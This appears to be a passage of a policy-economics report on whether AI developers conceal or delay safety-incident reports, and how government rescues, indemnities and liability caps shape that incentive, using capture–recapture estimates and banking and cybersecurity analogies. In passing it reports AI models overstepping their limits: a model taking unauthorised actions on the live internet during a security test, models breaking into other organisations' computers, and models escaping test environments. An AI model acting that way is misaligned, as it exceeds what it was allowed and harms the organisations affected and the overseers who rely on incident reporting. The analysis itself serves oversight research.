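The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. This is often untrue, because some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose 40 incidents occurred and eight of them were conspicuous. The developer lists all eight and four of the rest. The outsider lists six of the eight and four of the rest that the developer didn't list. The lists again have 12 and 10 entries with six in common, and the formula again gives 20, which is half the true number.

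Copying has a similar effect. If the outsider had taken all 10 incidents from the developer's own announcements, all 10 would be on both lists, the estimate would be 12, and the developer's record would look complete. Public databases of AI incidents have this weakness when they rely on what companies disclose. The OECD's entry on Anthropic describes incidents that Anthropic had already announced, so it can't help show whether Anthropic missed any.

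The estimate can also be too high if outsiders look mainly for incidents that the developer left out, because few incidents will then be on both lists. The two sides have to agree on what an incident is and which entries match. With numbers this small, a dispute over one match changes the estimate a lot, since five shared incidents would give 24 and seven would give 17.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a very small outside count of incidents. On August 4, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. This incident was not among the three Anthropic had disclosed five days earlier.

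| | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's July list | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute's August report | 1 |
| On both lists | 0 |

No incident appears on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. The lists don't overlap because Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations, while the institute reported on one that it had run itself. The institute's report shows that Anthropic's list did not cover every such incident involving its models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic missed or concealed anything in the tests it reviewed. To check for that, an outsider would have to examine the same runs, which Anthropic's planned review by METR might make possible.

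Victims can't be relied on to supply the second list either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

California could eventually estimate the number of incidents better than any outsider. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), a Cal OES portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public, and employees who work on incident risk can report certain dangers and violations to the attorney general. Officials could base an estimate on how much these reports overlap. But employees are more likely to come forward when their employer has stayed silent, so the overlap would probably be too small and the estimate too high.

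Capture–recapture estimates how many incidents are missing, but researchers need dates to find delays. In the earlier example of a developer that reported five incidents in each of two years, sorting the reports by incident date would show that eight happened in the first year and two in the second. With enough reports, a researcher could also test whether the developer waits longer to report after a bad month, much as bank researchers test whether provisions rise with income. California will hold these dates, but people outside government may not be able to run these checks using its anonymised summaries.

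Delaying reports doesn't always make a developer's safety record look steadier. Anthropic's incidents began in April, but it announced all three on one day in July, which made its public record more uneven than the events were. Evidence of smoothing would be delays that repeatedly moved reports from bad periods to quiet ones, and three incidents from one developer are far too few to show this.

### Failing to detect and choosing not to report

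An incident can be missing from the public record because the developer never found it or because the developer found it and didn't report it. The record looks the same in both cases, so capture–recapture can't distinguish them. An auditor with access to the developer's internal incident log could tell which incidents the developer had found but not reported.

Suppose the same developer, which has published 12 incidents, has 18 in its internal log. The outsider's list has 10, nine of which are in the log. The estimated total is (18 × 10) / 9, which is again 20, so the developer detected 18 incidents and probably missed about two. It published 12 of the 18 and chose to leave the other six out of the public record. That may have been legal, since the six may have been too minor to report or may have been reported only to a regulator.

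A developer could hide an incident by leaving it out of the log, so an auditor would also want the raw transcripts and the alarms from automated monitors. Developers may not keep these records for long. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, which may be too short for a problem that develops slowly. Anthropic found its April incidents in July. If a company had deleted its logs after six months and begun looking in November, it would have found nothing from April, and nobody could have told whether it had known about the incidents.

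All the public evidence suggests that Anthropic had failed to detect its three incidents before it began a full review. It then found them within two days, and it has admitted that its earlier monitoring was too thin. Detection also depends on how much a company chooses to spend on looking. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure, when not knowing about such incidents had suddenly become riskier.

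Punishing developers only for withholding known incidents could make this worse. Suppose a second developer also had 20 incidents but made little effort to look for them, found eight and published all eight. Its record would be a third shorter than that of the developer that found 18 and published 12. A regulator that compared only what each company knew with what it reported would penalise the developer that had searched more thoroughly.

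## Would an expected government rescue make developers report incidents more fully?

An expected rescue would probably not make developers report incidents much more fully, at least not today's leading ones. If the tail-risk explanation is right, banks with state backing smooth less because lenders who expect the state to repay them care less whether the bank looks safe. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised huge sums from shareholders, whom a rescue may not protect, and they also have to satisfy customers and regulators. An expected rescue could even lead a developer to hide more, if it thought the state would not rescue a company with a bad safety record.

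### From volatile income to a bad safety record

The bank manager's choice carries over to a developer with few changes. Let h be the share of its incidents that a developer delays, downgrades or leaves out. It keeps hiding incidents until the extra gain from looking safe no longer exceeds the extra cost:

F′(h) × (A − B) = I′(h) + G′(h)

F′(h) is how much a little more hiding raises investors' belief that the developer is safe. A is what they would pay for the shares or debt of a safe developer, and B is what they would pay for those of a risky one. The right-hand side is the extra cost from scrutiny by investors and officials. As with banks, a rescue that raises B more than it raises A narrows the gap between them and weakens the reason to hide.

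An expected rescue raises the value of a risky developer's debt by more than a safe developer's only if it covers the kind of loss that a bad safety record predicts. Suppose a developer's debt is worth 100 if the developer is safe and 90 if it is risky, and lenders begin to expect that the government would rescue developers, but only in an industry-wide funding crash. Such a crash is about as likely to hit a safe developer as a risky one, so the two values might rise to 103 and 93. The gap is still 10, and the developer has as much reason to hide incidents as before. Most of the American argument about backstops since November 2025 has been about rescues from industry-wide funding crashes.

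Investors also have to be able to infer something about the chance of a disaster from the record. In the bank model they can, because a bank with a high chance of ruin also has larger swings in ordinary years. Minor AI incidents and disasters plausibly share causes too. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did limited damage, but a more capable model might do far more by the same route. But a developer that looks harder finds more incidents, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Investors who understood this might learn little from the number of incidents, and F′(h) would then be small with or without a rescue.

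Developers hide only bad news, and the tail-risk prediction is less certain for bad news because a guarantee also makes a bank less afraid of moving a shortfall into a disastrous year. A backstop could likewise make a developer less afraid of delaying an incident report into such a year, which would partly offset the effect of the narrower price gap. This offset doesn't apply to suppressed incidents, because they never appear in a later year's record.

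### Where the leading developers get their money

OpenAI raised about $11 billion in early November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. This was the first part of a round that may reach $20 billion, according to *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relays Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but cut its plans after investors sold AI shares heavily. It had raised $122 billion in March.

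Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering later in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). SpaceX, a rival of Anthropic and one of its largest customers, had initially raised $75 billion in its own share sale in June.

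For companies like these, the main financial reward for looking safe is a higher share price. If a poor safety record had lowered Anthropic's offer price by 10%, the sale would have raised about $8 billion less.

Anthropic had little need to borrow even before the sale. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Some investors held notes, a form of debt, but these had in effect already turned into shares.

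Companies other than the developers have done much of the borrowing behind AI. Oracle sold shares and bonds in November and arranged credit from its suppliers to pay for the infrastructure it is building for OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle and its bondholders would suffer if OpenAI stopped paying, so they have much the same interest in its survival as its own lenders. Anthropic has similar obligations. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times its cash. A rescue that kept a developer paying its bills would protect these suppliers, so it would reassure more people than the developer's own debt suggests.

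Shareholders also differ from a bank's depositors in that they cannot demand their money back when they are frightened. They can only sell their shares to somebody else, which lowers the share price but leaves the company with its cash. A bad incident would therefore hurt a developer mainly when it next tried to raise money, which gives it more time than Silicon Valley Bank had and makes concealment less urgent.

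The bank model also assumes that the manager wants only to sell securities at a good price. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's founders also own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so unhappy investors can't outvote them on those matters. Both facts could make what Anthropic reports depend less on its share price. I would not put much weight on them, though, because a company with $800 billion of commitments will probably have to raise money again.

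### Rescues for lenders and rescues for shareholders

How much an expected rescue weakens the reward for looking safe depends on whether the developer sells debt or equity (shares). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer that looks safe gets $10 more for every $100 of debt than one that looks risky, and $30 more for every $100 of equity. If investors come to expect a rescue that repays lenders, the gap for debt shrinks from $10 to $4, as in the earlier bank example. The gap for equity shrinks only from $30 to $29, because shareholders would still lose nearly everything if the company failed.

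If e is the share of its money that the developer raises as equity, its reward for looking safe is

(1 − e) × debt gap + e × equity gap

For a developer that raises 80% as equity, this is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 without a rescue and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 29 = 24 with one.

| Share raised as equity | Reward without a rescue | Reward with a rescue for lenders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | 60% |
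| 50% | 20 | 16.5 | 18% |
| 80% | 26 | 24 | 8% |
| 100% | 30 | 29 | 3% |

The same rescue removes most of the reward at a firm funded mainly by debt, but hardly any at one funded mainly by equity. Counting suppliers as lenders makes only a modest difference. If all $800 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments counted as debt, next to $1.5 trillion of equity, the reward would fall by about 12%. That figure is probably too high, since a supplier that lost Anthropic as a customer could sell some of the computing power elsewhere.

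The result depends heavily on the assumption that the equity gap barely moves. This assumption is reasonable because a safety incident can cost shareholders money through a lost contract, a delayed model or a new law long before it threatens to ruin the company, and a rescue doesn't compensate them for these losses. Lenders lose money only if the company can't repay them, and a rescue covers that case.

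A rescue that also protected shareholders would further reduce the reward for looking safe at developers funded mainly by equity. If it cut the equity gap from 30 to 12, the developer with 80% equity would lose 60% of that reward, the same share as the firm funded wholly by debt. A government could protect shareholders by buying new shares at a generous price or by giving the company enough work to keep its existing owners in place.

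### Customers, regulators and the public

A developer's safety record has more readers than a bank's loan loss provisions, and most of them have worries that a rescue can't remove.

| Reader | What a bad record suggests | What a rescue for lenders changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders and suppliers | The developer may stop paying | Most of the worry goes |
| Shareholders | Lower profits, perhaps ruin | Very little |
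| Business customers | The model may harm them, or the service may end | Only the second worry shrinks |
| Regulators and legislators | The public may be in danger | Nothing, or they worry more because public money is at stake |

Anthropic tries to win business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A few customers provide much of its revenue, and it tells investors that losing even one could hurt it. Customers are a developer's closest equivalent to bank depositors because they can leave quickly. The US Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two fell out over military use (Fortune, 2026). That dispute wasn't about a safety incident, but it shows how quickly a large customer can leave.

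Customers may care a little about a rescue. A business that has built its software around one model would be glad to know the developer would survive a bad year, but a promise of public money would not reassure it about an agent that might delete its files.

Suppose extra sales and lighter regulation make looking safe worth a further 20 to the developer in the last example, and a rescue doesn't change that amount. For a developer with 80% equity, an expected rescue then reduces the total reward from 46 to 44, or by 4% instead of 8%.

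An AI disaster, unlike most bank failures, could mostly hurt people who never dealt with the firm. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic incident could harm the public and cause losses beyond what insurers could cover. Investors care about that harm only as far as it hurts the developer, so the price gap A − B understates the public's interest in an honest record even when no one expects a rescue. A rescue that repays investors also does nothing for the people at risk.

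### Would anyone check the record more closely?

The bank model has three channels besides tail risk, and all three seem weaker for AI developers if a rescue protects only lenders.

In the investor-monitoring channel, protected lenders stop studying a bank's accounts, which makes smoothing easier. Lenders to an AI developer have less monitoring to give up, because there is no accounting standard for incidents and no auditor signs off on the number. Companies that sell shares to the public do have some duty to disclose, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic's first public filing spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks. But those pages mostly describe what could happen, so a shareholder who wanted to know how many models had escaped their test environments that year would need other information. Shareholders whom a rescue would not protect would still have whatever reason they had to ask for it.

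The government-monitoring channel depends on officials monitoring more closely because the state might have to pay. Bank supervisors already have the staff and legal power to do that. No equivalent body examines AI developers' finances and safety to protect public money. An implicit guarantee makes it hard to set one up, because a White House that says it will never bail out an AI company can't easily justify inspections meant to reduce the cost of a bailout.

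In the United States, a rescue would probably use federal money, but developers report incidents to state officials in California and, from 2027, in New York and Illinois. A federal rescue would cost those officials' offices nothing, so the prospect of one gives them no new reason to question a report with little detail.

If an expected rescue led developers to take more risk (moral hazard), they would have more incidents and so more to hide. Cordella and colleagues' model of bank guarantees suggests that this effect is small when owners supply most of the money. With informed lenders and owners putting in 15%, a full guarantee cut the chance that the bank's loans would be repaid from 70% to 61.5%. Raising the owners' share to 80% in the same formula gives a fall from 70% to only 68%, because a guarantee makes less difference to a firm that borrows little. The model is about loans, not AI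 testing, so only the direction of these results carries over.

That changes if the rescue also protects shareholders. In Cordella and colleagues' model, protecting shareholders always weakens the incentive to be careful. This kind of rescue would therefore encourage risk-taking the most, even though it would also do the most to reduce the reward for looking safe. A developer would have more incidents, though less reason to hide each one.

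Even a developer that stopped caring how safe it looked might not report more. The July 2026 disclosures were voluntary under Californian law, and publishing such accounts benefits a company partly by reassuring people. In the version of Cordella and colleagues' model where a bank can pay for disclosure, a fully guaranteed bank pays for none. A developer with a similar guarantee might complete its compulsory reports more honestly but publish fewer voluntary ones. Because the law currently requires so few reports, the loss of voluntary reports could easily outweigh the gain in honesty.

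### A rescue that a bad record could forfeit

The argument so far assumes that the chance of a rescue doesn't depend on how the developer behaves. That was roughly true of the Landesbanken before 2005, because their creditors had a legal right to payment under the state guarantees. Without such a guarantee, politicians would decide whether to rescue a developer when it got into trouble, and they might not want to help a company known for dangerous accidents.

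Trout argues that a public backlash makes a bailout less likely. If so, the tail-risk channel is weaker, because it depends on investors expecting a rescue after an AI disaster, when the public would be angriest. The developer also has a new reason to hide smaller incidents, since each one it reports could add to the anger.

Suppose a rescue would be worth $20 billion to a developer's owners, and each incident the developer reports lowers the chance of getting it by two percentage points. Hiding one incident would then be worth $400 million to the owners (0.02 × $20 billion), or $1 billion if the rescue were worth $50 billion. By comparison, California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

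Those sums apply to a developer that is already in trouble. A developer with a 5% chance of ever needing a rescue would value the concealment at $20 million. The motive to conceal incidents is strongest at companies close to failure, which fits the evidence that failing American banks managed their earnings more than other banks did.

The developer also has to consider what happens if somebody finds out. Suppose there is a 10% chance of exposure, and that an exposed cover-up lowers the chance of a rescue by ten percentage points and costs the developer another $3 billion in lost business. Leaving aside any other cost of reporting, the developer compares these amounts:

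| Value of the rescue | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | Report |
| $50 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion | Hide |

The larger rescue tips the developer from reporting into hiding. In general, let R be the value of the rescue, a the fall in its probability from a report, b the fall from an exposed cover-up, d the chance of exposure and K the other costs of exposure. The developer hides the incident if

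a × R > d × (b × R + K)

If a is greater than d × b, a larger rescue makes hiding more attractive. If a is smaller, the developer stands to lose more of the rescue by hiding than by reporting, so this motive never favours concealment. With the numbers above, the effect reverses when the chance of exposure passes 20%.

The chance that a rescue would expose hidden incidents probably depends on why the developer needs help. After a disaster that killed people, investigators would search the company's logs and interview its staff, and could well find earlier incidents it had hidden. Nobody would have much reason to look after a stock market crash, so a developer hoping for a financial rescue could expect a hidden incident to stay hidden. However, its safety record might also matter less to the politicians deciding whether to help.

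Two percentage points per incident is a guess, and the true figure could be far smaller. Anthropic's quarrel with the government in 2026 suggests that state support depends on much besides safety. The company lost most of its work for the Department of War in a dispute over military use, and in June it was sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. If personal relations and military policy decide who gets help, one more incident report may hardly matter. An alarming record could conceivably even raise the chance of intervention, if officials wanted to keep a dangerous model out of a bankruptcy sale, though they could take over the model without saving the shareholders.

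Other developers may also want incidents kept quiet. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping new rules. If one developer's report lowered the chance of a $20 billion rescue by two percentage points at each of five developers, withholding it would be worth a combined $2 billion to them. Trout describes similar pressure in the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and when the case began to reveal damning information about both companies, they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who feared more bad publicity. Those owners were not trying to protect a government rescue, but the case shows that companies with a shared reputation will press each other to keep quiet.

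### When a rescue would change the incentive

The effect of a rescue depends on what sets it off, whom it protects and whether the developer can lose it.

| Type of rescue | Incentive to smooth incidents |
|---|---|
| It covers AI disasters, protects whoever buys the developer's securities, and doesn't depend on the safety record | Falls, unless the developer takes much more risk |
| It repays lenders, but the developer sells mostly shares | Almost unchanged |
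| It covers only an industry-wide funding crash and doesn't depend on the safety record | Almost unchanged |
| A bad record could forfeit it, and hidden incidents will probably stay hidden | Rises, and by more for a larger rescue |
| A bad record could forfeit it, but hidden incidents will probably come out and cost the developer more than reporting would | Falls |

American AI developers have not been promised a rescue. Any they can now expect would more likely follow a financial crash than an AI disaster, and would depend on politicians' goodwill. Under these conditions, the incentive to smooth reported incidents stays about the same or rises. To reduce it, as Dantas and colleagues found state guarantees do in banks, a government would have to convince investors, including shareholders, that it would protect them after an AI disaster whatever the developer had done. Few governments would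 want to promise this in advance, and investors would have good reason to doubt one that did.

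## Would protection from damage claims make developers report incidents more fully?

Protection from damage claims would give developers less reason to keep quiet about the few incidents that could lead to enormous lawsuits, because victims can use an incident report as evidence against the company that wrote it. An indemnity reduces what the company would pay if it lost in court, so it doesn't have to work through investors' expectations, as a rescue does. But protection could also make developers look less hard for incidents of every kind, so their records might not become any fuller.

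### What a report costs in court

Suppose a developer's model causes a disaster and the victims claim $500 billion, but the developer can pay at most $50 billion. If a candid incident report raises the victims' chance of winning by one percentage point, it costs the developer $500 million on average (0.01 × $50 billion). An indemnity for everything above $15 billion cuts that cost to $150 million.

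In general, the report's expected cost to the developer is the rise in the victims' chance of winning, multiplied by the smallest of three amounts: the claim, what the developer can pay, and the amount above which the state pays. The table again assumes a rise of one percentage point.

| Developer can pay | Claim | Cost of reporting, no indemnity | Cost with an indemnity above $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
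| $200 billion | $500 billion | $2 billion | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $500 billion | $500 million | $150 million |
| $10 billion | $500 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

The indemnity matters most to the richest developer, which has the most to lose in court. Anthropic held $131 billion even before its public offering, so today's leading developers may be closer to the first row than to the second.

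With the indemnity, a developer could be franker about how much damage a disaster did, but not necessarily about whether it was at fault. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that harm beyond what a company can pay doesn't affect its finances. A developer that can pay $50 billion therefore loses nothing in court by admitting that the disaster did $500 billion of damage rather than $100 billion. With the indemnity, the same would be true of any damage above $15 billion. Admitting that it had ignored a warning would still cost it money, because that affects whether it loses the case at all.

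These sums also assume that the disaster has already happened. Most reports are about smaller events, and might later be used to show that the developer knew of a danger. If a minor escape has a 1% chance of leading to the $500 billion claim, reporting it costs the second developer in the table an expected $5 million without the indemnity and $1.5 million with it. Neither amount would matter much to a company of that size.

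Hiding an incident also carries a legal risk. Suppose discovering a cover-up would raise the victims' chance of winning by ten percentage points. With a 5% chance of exposure, hiding the incident raises their chance by half a point on average, so the developer that can pay $50 billion saves $250 million by hiding it. The indemnity reduces that saving to $75 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, hiding the incident raises their chance by two points on average, so the developer saves $500 million by reporting it. The indemnity reduces that saving to $150 million, which in this case weakens the incentive to report.

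Exposure seems fairly likely in a lawsuit this large because the victims' lawyers can demand the company's internal records, although those records won't include findings that nobody wrote down.

### Where an indemnity changes little

Most incidents would lead to claims far below $15 billion, or to none. The break-ins of July 2026 did limited damage, and a near miss has no victim who could sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for larger punitive damages, so that a company whose system nearly caused a catastrophe would pay for the risk it had created. If courts adopted this proposal, reporting a near miss could become very expensive, and an indemnity that covered punitive damages would matter more.

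A judgment-proof developer already has less incentive to hide incidents, so an indemnity removes less of it. If the developer in the first example could pay the whole $500 billion, a candid report would cost it $5 billion. Its limited assets reduce that cost by $4.5 billion, and the indemnity reduces it by only another $350 million. Trout notes that for companies with considerable assets, judgment-proofness matters only in large catastrophes, which are also the only cases a high indemnity covers.

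An indemnity or liability cap set above what the developer can pay does not change how much the developer could lose by reporting an incident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes such a cap together with compulsory insurance. The insurance would make developers pay in advance for harm beyond their means, which should encourage care, but it could also make reporting more expensive if insurers raised premiums after each reported incident.

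An indemnity deals only with lawsuits, so developers would also still face fines, lost customers and new regulation. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that most organisations kept cyberattacks quiet when the law allowed it, because they feared reputational damage and scrutiny from regulators as well as lawsuits.

### How lawyers shape investigations of cyberattacks

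The best evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses information comes from companies hit by cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After an attack, American companies often let outside lawyers run the investigation. Courts generally protect communications made to obtain legal advice and documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, so the lawyers hope to keep the findings from anyone who sues.

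None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

When lawyers did allow a report, they often shaped its wording. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. Some lawyers kept recommendations out of reports because a company that had adopted, for example, only three of nine suggested fixes would look negligent if it were attacked again. Several were less willing to commission a report if the company's security had been very poor. The written record therefore makes incidents look milder than they were, much as deliberate smoothing would.

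Lawyers became more cautious after courts began ordering companies to hand over these reports. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and at most 25% did afterwards. In a later case, the law firm Clark Hill had to surrender a report even though its outside lawyers had directed the investigation (Alston & Bird, 2021). *Privilege Under Pressure* (Valdetero and Taetzsch, 2025) advises companies to give substantive updates by phone where possible, because emails are easy to forward.

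Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2023 ruling in which a company lost protection from disclosure for a full forensic report because it had disclosed a short one. An AI developer that voluntarily published a two-page account of an incident might likewise have to give victims its whole internal investigation, so it would be safer to publish nothing.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They did not record the conversations, and they left out companies' own general counsels. The lawyers may also exaggerate the danger of lawsuits, since doing so helps keep them in charge. The change after the Capital One ruling is stronger evidence because it links greater legal risk to fewer reports, but it rests on lawyers' recollections.

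Even if fear of lawsuits explains the missing reports, an indemnity for catastrophes might not bring them back. Companies evidently restrict their findings because of claims over stolen data, which are usually far smaller than $15 billion and which they would still have to pay under such an indemnity. The practice also spread from data theft to ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Lawyers still control ransomware investigations even though lawsuits have been less common after these attacks, so the practice may also continue under an indemnity.

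Schwarcz and Wolff think greater liability for AI companies could have a similar result, with insurers bringing in lawyers to limit claims without making the systems safer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues also see no reason why AI would avoid the problem. Both predictions are based on experience in cybersecurity. There is little public evidence from AI developers themselves, and some of it points the other way. In August 2026, Anthropic published an account in which it blamed its own poor operational security, although it had no special protection from claims.

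### Liability also pays for looking

The main argument against an indemnity is that a developer who expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for warning signs. Suppose a thorough search of test records costs $100 million and lowers the chance of the $500 billion disaster by half a percentage point, by finding faults the developer can fix. The developer would be liable for the disaster and could pay $50 billion.

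| Who bears the loss | Loss at stake | Value of the search | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Developer without an indemnity | $50 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Developer with an indemnity above $15 billion | $15 billion | $75 million | No |

The indemnity reduces the cost of a candid report and the value of looking for problems by the same 70%, because both depend on how much the developer could lose in court.

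The best-known study of the incentive to investigate risks is Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises its findings. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, the company gathers as much information about its risks as society would want. Under negligence, where only careless companies pay, the outcome depends on how courts define carelessness. The strict liability result holds only if the company bears the full loss. A judgment-proof developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, so it already gathers too little information.

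Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the analysis and find that a company may turn down information about its own risk even when it's free. Suppose an insurer would charge 2 for a safe activity and 10 for a dangerous one, and a company thinks its activity is equally likely to be either. The company pays 6 if it stays ignorant and either 2 or 10 if it finds out, so it may prefer the certain 6 if it dislikes risk. But knowing the risk would also let it choose the right precautions. Large companies can usually tolerate such gambles, so the result may matter little for leading AI developers.

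A developer with a free state indemnity pays no premium, so it has no reason to avoid learning bad news for fear that its premium will rise. But a private insurer can charge more at renewal after an accident, which keeps some of the pressure on the company to prevent accidents. A free indemnity doesn't provide that pressure, and the developer saves nothing by preventing the part of a loss that the state would cover.

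Liability can also discourage a company from looking for safety problems, because a written warning can be used against it in court. Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they softened security assessments made before any attack, and one told a security firm to leave a damning assessment in draft. Most interviewees still thought this rarely stopped companies from checking their defences, because preventing an attack was worth far more than avoiding the legal risk. That argument is weaker for AI, because a cyberattack hurts the company that failed to prevent it, whereas an AI disaster could mostly hurt outsiders. If a developer would lose its liability shield by ignoring a known danger, as under the stalled Illinois bill, it would have another reason to avoid finding dangers.

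### When customers read the report

Customers, as well as victims, might use a report against a company. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and customers who pay less for a product they believe is dangerous. In the model, a duty to disclose makes the company less willing to find out.

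Suppose customers would pay 20 for a perfectly safe product, less whatever harm they expect. Each company's product has an expected harm of 2 or 10, with equal probability, and half the companies find out which. If companies must disclose what they know, one that finds out charges 18 or 10, for an average of 14. One that doesn't find out also charges 14, because customers expect a harm of 6, so companies gain nothing on average by finding out.

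If companies are allowed to keep quiet, those that find good news announce it and charge 18, while those that find bad news say nothing, and customers can't distinguish them from companies that never looked. Two-thirds of the silent companies never looked and one-third are hiding bad news, so customers expect a harm of about 7.3 and pay about 12.7. A company that looks now earns about 15.3 on average, or 2.7 more than one that doesn't. In the full model, looking can still be profitable under a duty to disclose, but less so than when silence is allowed.

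Strict liability changes this, because customers know that the company will compensate them and so no longer care how dangerous the product is. The company has no reason to hide risks from them, and it still wants to know its risks because it pays for the harm. Under negligence, the companies in the model take enough care to avoid liability, so the results are the same as with no liability. American claims against AI developers rest largely on negligence and product-defect law, so developers are probably still discouraged, at least in part, from searching for risks.

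In this model, an indemnity and a liability cap have different effects on how candidly developers report incidents, even though the developer pays the same amount under both. Under an indemnity, the state pays the remaining damages, so customers who expect full compensation have little reason to avoid a developer with a bad record. A cap leaves customers to bear those losses, which gives them a reason to avoid such a developer and gives the developer a motive to hide its record from them. The difference is probably modest in practice, because money can't compensate a customer who has died, and many potential victims of an AI disaster would never have been customers.

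Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can at least sometimes find out whether a company knows about a risk, by demanding documents and testimony. The cyber interviews suggest that a company could make this harder by having investigators deliver bad news only in conversation. Their model also leaves out the possibility that disclosing a risk makes a company more likely to lose in court, which is the reason an indemnity is attractive.

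### More candour about fewer incidents

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many it finds and what share of those it discloses. With an indemnity, a developer could disclose a larger share of the incidents it finds but still tell the public about fewer, because it monitors less. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents, finds 16 and reports half of those, or eight. After it receives an indemnity, it cuts back its monitoring and finds only eight, but reports three-quarters of them, or six.

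With that improvement in candour, the record shrinks if the number of incidents found falls by more than a third. Nobody has measured how protection from damage claims would affect AI developers' candour or the number of incidents they find. Developers have other reasons to monitor their models, including customers who want reliable products, so a fall of a third may be too pessimistic. The assumed improvement in candour may be too optimistic, because companies readily restrict findings over much smaller claims.

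An indemnity's effect on searching for incidents is also broader than its effect on reporting them. A developer can decide separately whether to report each incident, so an indemnity encourages candour only about those that might lead to a claim above the threshold. But the developer can't search only for those incidents, because nobody knows how serious an incident is until someone finds it. If the developer cuts back a general search like Anthropic's July review, it will miss minor incidents along with serious ones.

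## What happened to incident reporting where the state limits liability?

Several industries have worked under limits on damage claims for decades, and there is little evidence in their records that such limits make firms report more fully. The clearest increases in reporting came at French nuclear plants, after they came under closer public scrutiny, and in Danish air traffic control, after the law stopped punishing people who reported incidents and started punishing those who didn't. Neither increase followed a change in liability.

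Liability limits are hard to study alone because lawmakers often combine them with other rules.

| Industry | Protection from damage claims | Protection from punishment for reporting | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Liability cap and shared insurance | No general immunity | Yes, with inspectors based at the plants |
| US vaccines | A compensation scheme replaces most lawsuits | Not a main feature | Yes, with little checking |
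| Aviation | None from the reporting schemes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes for serious events, voluntary for many others |
| US workplace injuries | Workers usually can't sue their employer | The law bars retaliation against workers | Yes, with occasional inspections |

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to compensate the public after a nuclear accident and to encourage private companies to build reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the current layers of cover in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

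- Private insurers pay the first $500 million of damage outside the plant. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for this cover.
- The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion or so, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- If a court decides that claims may go higher still, each owner can owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
- Beyond that, Congress has committed itself to deciding whether more relief is needed.

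The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion. Above that amount, plant owners and victims have only an implicit guarantee, because Congress has promised to consider paying but hasn't committed to it.

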